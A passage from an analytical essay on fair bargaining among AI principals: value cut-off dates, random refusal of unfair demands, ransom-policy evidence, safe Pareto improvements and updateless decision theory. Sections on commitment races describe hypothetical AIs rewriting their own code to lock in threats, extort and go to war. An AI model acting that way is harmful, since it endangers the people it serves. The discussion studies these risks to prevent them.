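A snapshot from 2004 would leave out more than two decades of honest changes of mind. This conflicts with one of Yudkowsky's aims for CEV, to allow for moral growth. He noted that many living people could remember when Black Americans had to sit at the back of the bus, and wondered which practices of his own time would come to look as bad. He also asked whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagined Americans of 1800 recoiling from the America of 2000.

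Part of the answer is that the AI would start from people's old values and ask what they would have wanted if they had known more. If someone changed their mind after learning new facts or hearing a better argument, the AI should usually arrive at the same change. It seems less likely to recover a change that came from raising a child or from a friendship that could easily never have happened. Whether this kind of reflection would also remove values that people adopt for gain is an open question.

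In one respect, though, a snapshot makes it easier for people to change their minds. Suppose the community decides after the cut-off date that it could move the graves after all. With a snapshot it still gets 90 hectares, but with a filter it gets 50, because the AI uses the community's present values. The filter therefore gives people who acquired a hard value honestly a reason to keep it. To be consistent, it would have to remove values that people keep because of the scheme, as well as those they adopt because of it. The snapshot avoids this problem, but it leaves A with only 10 hectares because of a belief that nobody holds any longer.

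People born after the cutoff date have no earlier values for the scheme to use. With a date in 2004, that is everyone under 22, roughly a third of humanity. Arbital argues that CEV need not include the dead or other species from the start, because the people it does include can decide to add them if that is right. The young could also be left out at first and added later, but they would have to rely on the generosity of their elders. They can also protest being left out, which is one of Yudkowsky's reasons for including living people.

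One of Wei Dai's readers compared the problem to an inheritance. Under a simple will, children born after a death share whatever their parents received, while under a family trust they can benefit equally with everyone else. The simple will would stop a group from gaining by growing. If groups A and B each have ten members and 50 units at the cut-off date, and B then grows to 41 members, B's members still have 50 units between them, or about 1.2 each. Children in large families would therefore get less because of their parents' choice. The AI would also have to decide what those children want. Using their own values would let parents teach them to insist on 80 units, while using their parents' old values would give the children no say.

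It may be impossible to read people's old values. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, an online essay that proposes consulting only a small group of distinguished people, doubts that anyone could record the brains of everyone alive in enough detail. Nobody made such recordings in 2004, so the AI would have to infer people's values at that time from letters, purchases, votes and memories. Yudkowsky thought that even crude guesses about individuals might correctly predict some of what humanity as a whole would want. Such guesses may be enough to establish that most people don't want a catastrophe, but not whether B had a floor in 2004. Memories are especially unreliable evidence, since someone who has adopted a conviction may soon remember having always had it.

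A filter depends more on motives than on old records, and people can hide their motives even from themselves. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts other people. The AI looks through the history of Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalization. An AI that could do this might also notice that B's interest in ancestral graves began a week after B read about the scheme.

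Mixed motives are more difficult. If B would have had a floor of 60 anyway and raised it to 80 because of the scheme, the AI can use 60, which gives B 80 units instead of 90. But suppose B married into the community, came to love its traditions, and also knew what they would be worth in the bargain. If love alone would have been enough, the AI still counts the value. If B needed both reasons, B would not hold the value without the scheme, so the AI disregards it, however much of the motive was sincere. The preacher's followers are harder still, because the strategic motive was never theirs. If the AI disregards their values, they suffer for someone else's trick, and if it doesn't, every group has a reason to find such a preacher.

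### The critical date in territorial disputes

International courts have a similar problem when two countries claim the same territory. Once a dispute has begun, either side can put up buildings or publish maps to strengthen its case. Judges therefore set a critical date, the day the dispute took definite shape, and largely disregard what the parties did afterwards.

The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Sovereignty over Pulau Ligitan and Pulau Sipadan (Indonesia v. Malaysia)* (2002) concerned two tiny islands off Borneo. The two countries had asserted conflicting claims to them in 1969, during talks about the seabed. Sipadan had no permanent inhabitants until the 1980s, when it became a diving resort. Indonesia argued that nothing after 1969 should count, and complained that Malaysia had since published new maps and allowed the resort. Malaysia replied that a court could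 consider later activities if they continued ones begun before that date, and that tourists had started coming when diving became popular.

The International Court of Justice (2002) said that it could not consider later acts "unless such acts are a normal continuation of prior acts" and were not meant to improve the legal position of the party relying on them. It therefore looked mainly at what had happened before 1969. Neither side could show a title by treaty, so the Court asked who had actually governed the islands. The authorities in North Borneo, whose rights passed to Malaysia, had regulated the collection of turtle eggs since 1917, made Sipadan a bird reserve in 1933 and built lighthouses in 1962 and 1963. Neither the Netherlands nor, later, Indonesia had protested. The Court ruled for Malaysia by sixteen votes to one, without relying on the resort.

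Applied to values, this test would have the AI start from people's values on the cut-off date and accept a later change only if it followed naturally from those values and was not an attempt to gain a larger share. Suppose the community goes on burying its dead, so that the graves cover 82 hectares by the time the AI divides the land. The AI would accept this as a normal continuation, and the Nash solution would give the community 91 hectares. If the community had instead declared another 15 hectares of hillside sacred a month after the announcement, the AI would ignore the new claim, which would otherwise have raised the community's share to 97.5 hectares.

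The test would disadvantage sincere converts. Someone who takes up a new religion after the date has broken with their earlier values and so fails the continuity condition. The designers could drop that condition, but the AI would then have to rely entirely on its judgment of people's motives.

The test also would not stop early adopters. The Court's condition about motives applies only to acts after the critical date, so it would not have excluded a lighthouse built in 1968 by a government that saw the dispute coming. A critical date is also easier to set for a dispute between two countries, which usually has a recognizable beginning. In a later case between Malaysia and Singapore, according to the legal commentator Tanaka, the Court chose February 14, 1980, the day Singapore protested against a Malaysian map. But people learn about a plan for AI at different times, and many never do.

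The case is more useful when records are thin. The International Court of Justice noted that courts have often accepted very little evidence of authority over remote places when the other side could not make a better claim. An AI could likewise compare what is known about two parties without demanding proof from either. But the Court gave no weight to the Indonesian fishermen who had traditionally worked around the islands, because they had not acted under government authority. A community that has always looked after its graves but kept no records could lose in the same way to a sect with good records.

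## Committing in advance not to reward stubbornness

A cut-off date works only if the AI can find out when, or why, people came to hold their values. An AI that can't find out could treat all uncompromising demands alike and make sure that no one gains by making them. In the 100-unit game, this means refusing B's demand for 90 units. Once B has adopted the floor, A will be tempted to take the remaining 10, so A, or an AI acting for A, has to commit beforehand to refusing.

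The simplest commitment is flat refusal, where A accepts 50 units or more and rejects anything less. B then gets nothing by insisting on 90. But flat refusal is dangerous when people honestly disagree about what is fair. If A thinks each should get 50, B thinks B should get 51, and both refuse anything less, they lose all 100 units over a difference of one.

### Accepting an unfair demand just rarely enough

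In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Yudkowsky looked for a less brittle policy. In his example, two agents play four rounds of a game. They get 12 points each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they never do. One of them will accept only a deal that gives it 14 points and the other 9. The other would gain a point by agreeing, but if others know it accepts such deals, nobody will offer it anything better. Yudkowsky's principle is to accept an unfair deal only if the other side also gets less than it would from a fair one. An agent that considers 12 points each fair could therefore settle for 10 if the other side gets 11. This wastes some points, but it doesn't reward the other side for asking for more.

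A reader of the post suggested doing the same thing with probabilities. If the other side insists on 13 points and offers you 11, you accept 80% of the time and otherwise refuse to cooperate. The other side then expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12 points, the same as the fair deal would have given it. *Ultimatum game*, an encyclopedia entry on a bargaining experiment, credits Yudkowsky with a version in which you accept slightly less often, so that the other side does a little worse by making the unfair demand.

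Suppose that B's fair share of the 100 units is 50 and B demands d units, where d is more than 50. If A accepts with probability p, B expects p × d units. The demand doesn't pay if this is less than 50, so A needs

p < 50/d

For a demand of 90, the limit is 50/90, or about 0.556. If A accepts 55% of the time, B expects 49.5 units and A expects 5.5. The remaining 45% of the value is wasted.

| B demands | A accepts | B expects | A expects | Average waste |
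|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 98% | 49.98 | 48.02 | 2 |
| 60 | 83% | 49.8 | 33.2 | 17 |
| 80 | 62% | 49.6 | 12.4 | 38 |
| 90 | 55% | 49.5 | 5.5 | 45 |

The more B demands, the less B gets, but an honest disagreement over one unit now leads to an average loss of only 2 units instead of 100. According to *Ultimatum game*, Yudkowsky proposed this in response to Armstrong's proof that a bargaining rule cannot both avoid waste and give nobody a reason to lie. His version allows a little waste to remove the reason to lie.

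B loses only half a unit by demanding 90, so small exceptions to the rule can make the demand worthwhile. If B can try once more after a refusal, B succeeds about 80% of the time and gets 72 units on average, so the refusal has to be final. If more than about 1.2% of the people B might face always give in, demanding 90 is worthwhile even though everyone else follows the rule. If 10% always give in, everyone else has to lower their acceptance rate from 55% to about 50% to prevent this.

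*Ultimatum game* suggests that such pushovers may explain why real people are harsher than the rule requires. In the experiment, one person proposes how to divide $10, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. In one set of results, people accepted $5 in 96% of cases, $4 in 79% and $3 in only 45%. Under the rule, someone who thought $5 was fair could accept $3 in up to 71% of cases. Proposers who offered $3 ended up with $3.15 on average, while those who offered half got $4.80. An AI that handles every bargain itself can be more lenient than these people, because it can make sure that nobody is a pushover.

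### When an AI refuses on everyone's behalf

In the experiment, people who reject an offer give up their own money, but an AI that refuses B's demand gives up what belongs to its principals. A, who did nothing wrong, expects 5.5 units instead of the 10 A would have had if the AI had given in. If the 100 units are everything that humanity will ever have, the AI is running a 45% risk of losing all of it.

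The waste grows with the number of principals. Suppose ten people have a fair share of 10 units each, and B demands 46, which leaves 6 for each of the others. For the demand not to pay, the AI now has to accept it less than 10/46, or about 22%, of the time. If the AI accepts 21% of the time, B expects 9.7 units, the others expect 1.3 each, and 79% of the total is wasted on average. Among eight billion people, the AI would have to accept a demand for half of everything less than once in four billion times, so one stubborn person could leave everyone else with almost nothing.

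But the AI needs to destroy something only if it needs B's agreement. An AI that already controls the units can give B a fair share and no more, which leaves A with 50 units instead of 5.5. In the group of ten, B gets 10 units and the other nine can keep bargaining among themselves over the remaining 90. Where possible, this is much better than random refusal.

Letting sincere holders exchange their fair share for a gamble can also be better for them than random refusal. Under random refusal, the community with the burial ground has a 55% chance of 90 hectares, which is worth 0.275 to it on a scale where all 100 hectares are worth 1. A coin toss for all the land is worth 0.5. Some members may refuse to gamble with the graves, but random refusal also leaves the graves to chance.

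Fair shares don't help if the principals have to make one decision together, such as what kind of successor AI to build, or if B can block the whole project. B could also use a fair share to threaten the others. In these cases, the designers still have to decide whether to refuse.

### Whose idea of fairness

Yudkowsky's post openly assumes a "magical" definition of a fair outcome and discusses only how to use it. *Cooperative Oracles*, a later attempt to formalize the idea, gives each player a set of outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited, so it also takes the players' standards of fairness as given.

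This does little harm when people's standards are similar. But the community may think its fair share is 90 hectares, because 80 are graves and it should get half of the rest. That would leave 10 hectares as A's fair share. If A insisted on 50, a community that followed the rule would agree less than 20% of the time. Both sides would usually get nothing, even though both were following the rule in good faith.

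In the discussion of the post, Stuart Armstrong proposed a less wasteful alternative, in which each side gets whatever the other considers fair for it. The community would then get 50 hectares and A would get 10. Exaggerating would neither increase nor reduce anyone's own share, so a community with the slightest grudge might say that A deserved nothing. Yudkowsky's small penalty gives people a reason not to exaggerate.

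Another reader wanted to give whatever was left over to a third party so that nothing was wasted. An AI with many principals could easily do that with the other 40 hectares. But the reader saw that the third party might bribe one of the others to disagree, and that the scheme fails if everyone has to be part of the same deal.

### People the refusal cannot deter

Random refusal deters only people who are still deciding whether to become stubborn. The community is not making that decision, so refusing its demand 45% of the time deters no one.

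*Ultimatum game* makes an exception for demands that nobody designed. If someone has built a robot that rejects any offer below $9, you should offer it $9 at most 55% of the time, because otherwise people will build more such robots. But it would be silly to turn down a field's grain because the amount was "unfair". People in the experiment seem to make the same distinction. They are far more likely to accept $2 when they know the rules prevented the proposer from offering more.

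A sincere community is more like the field than the robot. If the AI could always tell sincere holders from strategic adopters, it could ignore strategic values, as the filter version of the cut-off rule does. But even a poor test of sincerity would help. Suppose the AI identifies 45% of strategic adopters and gives them nothing, while everyone else gets 90 units. An adopter then expects 49.5 units, the same as under random refusal. If the test wrongly flags 5% of sincere holders, the community keeps its burial ground 95% of the time, compared with 55% under random refusal. However, the designers would have to know how accurate the test was, and adopters would try hard to pass it.

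The AI also has to carry out its refusals. Suppose B adopts the floor anyway, perhaps because B doesn't believe the AI. If the AI then refuses, A loses 10 units and B loses 90, so both would prefer it to give in. An AI that wants to serve them therefore has a reason to abandon its commitment just when it matters, unless it makes decisions in a way that would lead it to refuse even without a commitment.

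B may also have committed first. A critic of *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a blog post about the rule, objected that whoever commits first still has the advantage. B could say that its floor was in place before the AI announced its odds, so the odds are irrelevant. The same critic thought that announcing the odds might encourage optimists to make a low offer and hope to be lucky, which they could not do if the AI refused all low offers.

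The author had used the rule at work. He told a manager that he would certainly stay if he got the best performance rating, but only with 90% probability if he got an average one. He got an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die and stayed. His employer took this well, but the workplace was a risk analysis team at a financial company. A reader warned that in most workplaces it would cause a lasting loss of trust. People would probably be even less understanding if an AI's random number decided what happened to their burial ground.

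### Making failure less costly

Refusal deters people because failing to agree is harmful, but the parties might be able to avoid some of that harm. In 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent catastrophic conflict between AIs, published a research agenda on doing this through safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how parties bargain that leave all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. The parties make the same demands as before and agree only on a less destructive outcome if they fail to reach a deal, so they don't have to agree on what is fair.

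In one of the agenda's examples, two parties negotiate over the values of a future AI. One demands half of the influence. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. These demands are incompatible, so the device goes off. With a safe Pareto improvement, they make the same demands, but if neither gives way, they struggle for control without using the device.

A surrogate goal works in a similar way. Suppose A's AI starts to care about a worthless token, and gives in to threats against the token as readily as to threats against A. If threatening the token is slightly easier, B will do that instead. A then loses nothing of value if B carries out the threat. This might work with someone who makes threats for gain, but not with Cederborg's fanatics, who want the heretics themselves to suffer.

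These agreements leave the reward for intransigence intact. A flexible party still hands over 90 units, because the agreement applies only when neither side gives way. They can even make people more stubborn. In the game of Chicken, each party adopted the floor 80% of the time and expected 18 units. Suppose two stubborn parties can now save x units each. The probability of adopting the floor that leaves each party indifferent becomes

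q = 40/(50 − x)

If x is 5 and the parties still adopt the floor 80% of the time, each expects 21.2 units. But being stubborn is now less risky, so they adopt the floor more often, about 89% of the time, and each expects only 14.4 units. If x is 10, a stubborn party never does worse than a flexible one. Everyone then has a reason to adopt the floor, and if they all do, they get 10 units each.

The Center on Long-Term Risk recognizes this danger and expects parties to join only if joining doesn't encourage higher demands. It discusses two possible conditions. Participation independence means a party demands what it would have demanded if the other side had not joined. Foreknowledge independence means it demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't join. For example, an AI that expects the other side to join might demand 60% whether or not the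 other side actually joins. If the AI would have demanded 50% had it known the other side wouldn't join, it satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence.

The agenda counts changes of values as commitments, but participation independence seems too weak a condition for them, because someone who adopted a floor years ago will keep it whether or not the other side joins. To check foreknowledge independence, the AI would have to reconstruct part of that person's life, just as it would to filter out strategic values.

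Safe Pareto improvements seem more useful when both sides are sincere. If two communities claim the same burial ground because of long-held beliefs, an agreement that spares them a fight is unlikely to strengthen either side's beliefs, though it still wouldn't settle who gets the ground.

### Outlawing threats

The designers could give everyone a fair share and forbid people to use it for threats. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill are fairly hopeful that people with different values could trade in a world with advanced AI, but they also explain why threats matter so much. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. Whether or not he does, Bob will probably think the world would have been better without her.

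Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that on many moral views, bad things count for more than good things. If so, people could destroy most of the value of the future by carrying out threats that use only a small fraction of its resources. People with better values may also be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of what they have to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat.

Moorhouse and MacAskill say it is not obvious that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that such a system would be stable. They don't develop this doubt, and they admit they haven't studied threats in depth. There is little public research on the subject, partly because people worry that writing about threats will encourage them.

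*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests some reasons for the doubt. Threats destroy value overall, so people have an interest in preventing them as long as they don't know whether they will make or receive them. Someone who is confident of only making threats may lose that interest. Cederborg's fanatics might therefore refuse a ban, and a party that later became too strong for anyone to threaten would have a reason to leave the agreement. Everyone would also prefer to leave enforcement to others.

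The law would also need to define extortion. The essay defines it as threatening to make someone worse off than the default unless they hand something over, but people disagree about the default. If the default is that people look after only themselves, a law that punishes bystanders for not helping in an emergency counts as extortion. B's floor is probably not extortion, because B only threatens to walk away. If the law covered B's refusal to accept 20 units, it would seem to have to cover A's refusal to accept 10 as well.

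Without a ban, potential victims can try to make threats unprofitable. The ROSE value does this for some threats within a bargain, and random refusal can do it elsewhere. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice can press a button that destroys Bob's $10,000 and costs her $500, and she demands $1,000 for leaving it alone. If she always carries out her threat when he refuses, and he pays with probability p, she expects

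1,000p − 500(1 − p)

which is negative as long as p is below one third. Bob can therefore pay up to a third of the time without making the threat worthwhile. If pressing the button costs her nothing, he can never pay, because any chance of payment gives her a reason to try. If she enjoys pressing it, even a flat refusal may not stop her.

### What happened when governments refused to pay ransoms

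Governments have tried refusal. In March 1973, terrorists in Khartoum took two American diplomats hostage, and President Nixon said publicly, in answer to a reporter, that the United States would not give in to blackmail. Hours later the terrorists killed them both. Jenkins (2018) recounts in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a review for the research organization RAND, how Nixon's answer became general policy. The United States has since officially refused concessions to terrorist kidnappers, but it has sometimes broken this rule in secret, as when it sold arms to Iran in the 1980s to free hostages in Lebanon.

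*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) provides the best evidence that refusal works. The study compared three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries that reportedly pay ransoms, such as France, Germany and Italy. Its statistical model treats kidnappings as random events whose underlying rate can shift at certain dates, and estimates how that rate responds when kidnappers win concessions. It found that from 2001 to 2013, the kidnappers' successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. From 1978 to 2013, the increase was 26% to 57%.

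None of these countries practiced flat refusal. According to Jenkins, kidnappers won concessions in about 11% of cases involving Americans between 2001 and 2013, and in 10% of cases involving Britons. The rate for the ten countries that reportedly pay was 24%. So the study compares a low rate of concessions with one about twice as high, which is closer to a test of random refusal than of flat refusal.

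Other researchers have found no sign that refusing to pay ransoms protects people. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) collected public reports on 1,185 Western hostages taken since 2001. The largest groups were 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 Britons. It found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens became hostages. A 2015 study published at West Point, which Jenkins also reviews, found that kidnappers often take whoever is within reach.

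These findings conflict less than they seem to. New America compared totals for each country, and many more Americans than Italians may have been in dangerous places. The totals can't show how many Americans would have been kidnapped if the United States had paid ransoms. Brandt, George and Sandler tried to estimate this, but their result depends on separating the effect of concessions from everything else that changed in those years. Jenkins notes that al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans. He thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusal deters it. That seems reasonable, since kidnapping boomed in Argentina when companies began to pay.

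The evidence that hostages suffer when governments refuse to pay is clearer. New America found that jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, but only 33% of the Britons and 25% of the Americans. Americans made up about a fifth of the Western hostages but almost half of those murdered. Hatred of the United States probably explains part of the difference. But when France became less willing to pay in 2010 and attempted more rescues, more French hostages died. Most hostages had no say in the policy, and neither would A if an AI refused B's demand on A's behalf.

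Jenkins lists several reasons why a policy of refusing demands may not deter kidnappers. They may not know about the policy or may not believe it. They may also not care, because they want publicity or plan to make demands of someone else. An AI could reduce the first two problems by announcing its policy clearly and never breaking it. It would still have trouble deterring people who don't care, such as those who sincerely hold intransigent values and those who enjoy doing harm.

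Refusal can also shift the pressure to other targets. When Argentina's government took a hard line in the 1970s, guerrillas turned to the executives of private companies, and their ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. The kidnappings ended only when the military government destroyed the guerrilla groups in a brutal campaign against all opposition. If an AI never rewarded stubbornness, B might likewise stop bargaining with it and pressure A directly.

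## Updateless bargaining

An AI that makes decisions in the usual way needs a commitment in order to keep refusing B's demand. An updateless agent doesn't need one, because it follows the policy that looked best before it learned its present situation, even when another act now looks better.

### Choosing a policy from the prior

A policy specifies what an agent will do after each thing it might observe. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, define an updateless agent as one that picks the policy σ with the highest value of

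U(σ) = Σ p(σ → o) × u(o)

The sum is over all possible outcomes o, where u(o) is the utility of o and p(σ → o) is its probability if the agent follows policy σ. These probabilities come from the agent's prior, its beliefs at the start. An ordinary agent revises its probabilities after each observation and then picks the best act for the situation it seems to be in. An updateless agent's policy can also require different acts after different observations, but the agent always compares policies using its original probabilities.

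Martín Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, illustrates the difference with a standard puzzle. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $100. If it lands tails, he gives you $1,000, but only if he has worked out that you would have paid after heads. Once you have seen heads, paying only loses you money. But before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450, so an updateless agent pays even after seeing heads.

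Updateless decision theory also supports carrying out threats. In an example from *Updateless Decision Theory*, an online encyclopedia entry, Alice has threatened to punish Bob if he steals from her, although punishing him would leave her worse off too. Bob steals a little anyway. In standard game theory, he would not have stolen if he were sure she would punish him, but this solution is excluded because Alice has no reason to carry out her threat after the theft. Updateless decision theory does not require her to have a reason at that point, and under it following through is rational. The theory therefore supports B's ultimatums as readily as A's refusals.

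An explicit commitment covers only the cases someone thought to include. Suppose an AI, A, has promised to reject any demand for more than 50 units. If B then comes to love lakes and wants to flood A's valley, the promise doesn't cover that demand. An updateless AI can follow the policy toward such wishes that would have looked best before it knew that B had one. It can do this even in situations nobody foresaw, if it can work out what its prior implies about them.

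### How many people refusal has to deter

Suppose an AI acts for A and expects to face someone who might hold a value that makes them insist on more than 80 units. A share r of such people will adopt the value only if they expect the AI to concede. The rest hold it anyway, like the community with the burial ground. For now, assume that they all predict the AI's policy correctly.

If the policy is to concede, all of them hold the value and A gets 10 units. If the AI always refuses, the share r stay flexible and split the units evenly with A, while negotiations with the others fail. A then expects 50r units, which is more than 10 when r exceeds 0.2. The AI could also accept a demand for 90 units 55% of the time, just rarely enough that the demand doesn't pay. A then expects

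50r + 5.5(1 − r)

which is more than 10 when r exceeds about 0.10. With r at 0.3, conceding gives A 10 units, flat refusal gives 15 and random refusal gives almost 19.

If refusal deters every strategic adopter, everyone who still holds the intransigent value is sincere. An updateless AI refuses them even though it knows this, which is hard on groups like the community.

These limits apply when a failed negotiation leaves A with nothing. If it instead led to a fight in which A lost the equivalent of 100 units, r would have to exceed 0.73 for flat refusal to be better than conceding, and 0.55 for random refusal to be better. Macé and colleagues get a similar result for a game of Chicken in which Alice loses 1 if she gives way and 10 if she crashes. The other driver is either a normal one, who predicts her policy and responds sensibly, or a "crazy" one, who never swerves. Alice should keep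 going only if she thinks the chance of a crazy driver is below one in ten.

The AI's policy will deter fewer people if some misjudge it. If only half of potential adopters predict the policy correctly and the others adopt the value regardless, the limits double to 0.4 for flat refusal and about 0.2 for random refusal.

It also matters whom the AI serves. If it serves B as well as A and counts every unit equally, it should concede to a lone hardliner whatever r is, since A and B still share all 100 units. It would need some other good reason to refuse, such as a preference for equal shares or the danger that A will also become stubborn, which would bring back the game of Chicken.

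### Commitment races

B can be updateless too. Before learning anything about the AI, B may decide that insisting on 90 units is the best policy, and then stick to it even after discovering that the AI refuses. B can also make a binding commitment before the AI has settled on a policy.

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that a race to commit first could end very badly. He considers agents that care only about the consequences of their acts and not about how a situation arose. Such agents are bullies, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and also cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they are worried enough about their reputation. When two such agents meet, whichever commits first can largely control the other.

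An agent loses the advantage of being first if it learns what the other has committed to before making its own commitment, regardless of which of them commits earlier in time. It may learn this just by thinking about what the other is likely to do, so it has a reason to commit before thinking much. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a large number of commitments at once, so agents have a strong incentive to do it early, when they know least.

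In his main example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One regards any demand for more than the Nash solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. Many years later they meet and go to war, although each only wanted to defend itself.

The two standards can recommend very different splits. Suppose B has no use for more than 50 of the 100 units. The Nash solution gives each party 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 units and B about 33, because A could gain up to 100 units and B only 50. If A's AI has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B's to the Nash solution, their demands add up to about 117 units, and each AI will regard the other as the bully.

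One objection is that no intelligent AI would make such a stupid commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes AIs to commit before they have become wise enough to see the danger. They will weigh this pressure against the benefits of thinking longer, but will still commit earlier than would be best for them all.

Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo replies that people find it hard to bind themselves, whereas an AI could do so by changing its code. An AI might also be harder to retaliate against, and might not expect to meet others who would exploit a reputation for weakness. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that credible commitments, which can build trust between AI systems, can also enable extortion and brinkmanship.

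As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Fortunately, she couldn't bind herself to carry out the threat. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and is now glad he couldn't really commit to anything. He isn't sure commitment races will be a serious problem, but thinks solving bargaining could matter even more than giving AIs the right values.

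People change their values more slowly than an AI can rewrite its code, so a race between human principals to commit first would probably be less frantic. But some principals were committed before the race began. The community held its belief about the graves long before there was an AI to influence, so no policy the AI adopts now can predate that belief.

### Why the prior matters

Soto argues that updatelessness doesn't remove the underlying trade-off. If A lets its decision depend on what B does, A can avoid a disastrous clash, but B can exploit this by insisting on 90 units. If A ignores what B does, B can't exploit A, but the two may clash. The better choice depends on A's initial beliefs about B. In the 100-unit game, an AI whose prior puts r at 0.05 should concede, and one whose prior puts it at 0.3 should refuse. Nobody has measured r, so competent designers could easily end up on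 either side of the limit.

In the discussion of the post, Yudkowsky objected to the suggestion that updateless agents fear information. He said that an updateless agent reacts to what it learns as its past self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant. Soto agreed, and said the difficulty is deciding in advance which information the agent's actions should depend on. There is no rule for this that works whatever the agent believes. Agents with different priors will choose differently, and their policies may be incompatible.

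The agent can't get around this by gathering all the information first and then deciding what to use, because that decision would depend on the information. It also can't safely fix its prior permanently, since it would then keep acting on early mistakes. Soto therefore doubts that there is a fully satisfactory way to implement updatelessness. Many kinds of agent fall between updating on everything and never updating, and there is no agreed way to choose among them.

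As AIs get better at reasoning, they will find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to trick one another into accepting a smaller share. Many people expect superintelligent AIs to reason well enough to solve the problem, which Soto compares to expecting a stronger Go player to find it easier to beat a copy of itself. Soto thinks it unlikely (below 50%) that most superintelligences will settle on the same high degree of updatelessness and coordinate easily.

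One reader suggested that an AI should update on its own calculations but not on what it observes, so it would never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto replied that the line between the two is blurred, and that other agents might still benefit from committing before they had thought things through. The rule also seems to leave A open to exploitation in the 100-unit game. If A's AI can read B's mind and calculate that B will insist on 90 units, it should update on that result and take the remaining 10.

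Another reader thought that an agent who discovers that its opponent is committed to driving straight should sometimes drive straight too, just often enough to leave the opponent worse off for having committed. This is random refusal applied to Chicken. Soto shares the intuition but doubts that it solves the problem, because the opponent might respond by punishing anyone whose idea of fairness differs too much from its own.

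In the discussion of *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), a critic said that sufficiently smart agents could refuse unfair demands often enough to make them unprofitable. Anthony DiGiovanni, who leads the Center on Long-Term Risk's work on safe Pareto improvements, answered that this policy deters an agent from making unfair demands only if that agent knows about the policy. The agent may have committed to a demand earlier, when it expected a different policy.

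A false belief that the AI may be a pushover tempts B just as real pushovers would. If B thinks there is a probability c that the AI always concedes, and that otherwise it accepts a demand for 90 units with probability p, B makes the demand when

90c + 90p(1 − c) > 50

The table compares four acceptance rates. The middle column shows how large r must be for the AI's policy to be better for A than conceding, if B knows the policy. The last column shows the lowest probability B can assign to the AI always conceding and still make the demand.

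| AI accepts | Better than conceding if r exceeds | B demands 90 if c exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| never | 20% | 56% |
| 30% of the time | 15% | 37% |
| 50% of the time | 11% | 11% |
| 55% of the time | 10% | 1% |

Accepting 50% of the time instead of 55% lowers A's payoff only slightly and leaves much more room for error, but it is worse for the community.

Letting the parties read each other's code would help, but not enough to rule out incompatible demands. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies players who submit computer programs that can read one another and respond to what they find. Such programs can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Bargaining is harder because the players prefer different deals. Each player chooses the program that seems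 best given its beliefs about the other's program, and if those beliefs are wrong, the programs can still make incompatible demands.

The proposed remedy is renegotiation, a safe Pareto improvement in which programs that end up in conflict each propose a better outcome and accept it if their proposals match. Renegotiation can leave each side no worse off than if it had given in completely. In the 100-unit game, each side would then get at least 10 units, which is again enough to give everyone a reason to be stubborn.

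In another of the agenda's examples, two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, and neither can check what the other has done until both commitments are final. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the group has started testing whether current models will make commitments that would rule out remedies such as renegotiation, but a lack of staff is holding the work back.

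Some recent theoretical results are more hopeful, at least for agents that are alike. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies agents that treat themselves as part of the world they are predicting, and finds that their prior affects whether they cooperate. A prior that favors simple explanations gives extra weight to worlds containing two identical agents, because two identical agents take roughly half as much information to describe as two different ones. An agent with this prior expects its opponent to act as it does, so identical agents come to cooperate. But A and B are not identical, since their conflict comes from wanting different things.

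*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results, for several versions of updateless decision theory, about when agents would keep their properties over time. An AI that builds its own successors would need a similar kind of stability, since its refusals would deter nobody if people expected the next version to give in.

### Revising the prior

An updateless agent can also go wrong because its prior leaves out a possibility. Suppose the designers thought that everyone with a hard value had adopted it strategically. Their AI would put r at 1 and always refuse. Then it meets the community and realizes that people can hold such values sincerely.

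Macé and colleagues call an agent closed-minded if it keeps its old policy in such a case. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had at the start, had it known of the new possibility, and switches to the policy that would have been best under that prior. The AI therefore estimates how common sincere holders should have seemed before it met anyone, whereas in ordinary learning it would estimate how likely the community in front of it is to be sincere. If r comes out at 0.05, the AI concedes; at 0.5, it keeps refusing, though it should probably switch to random refusal.

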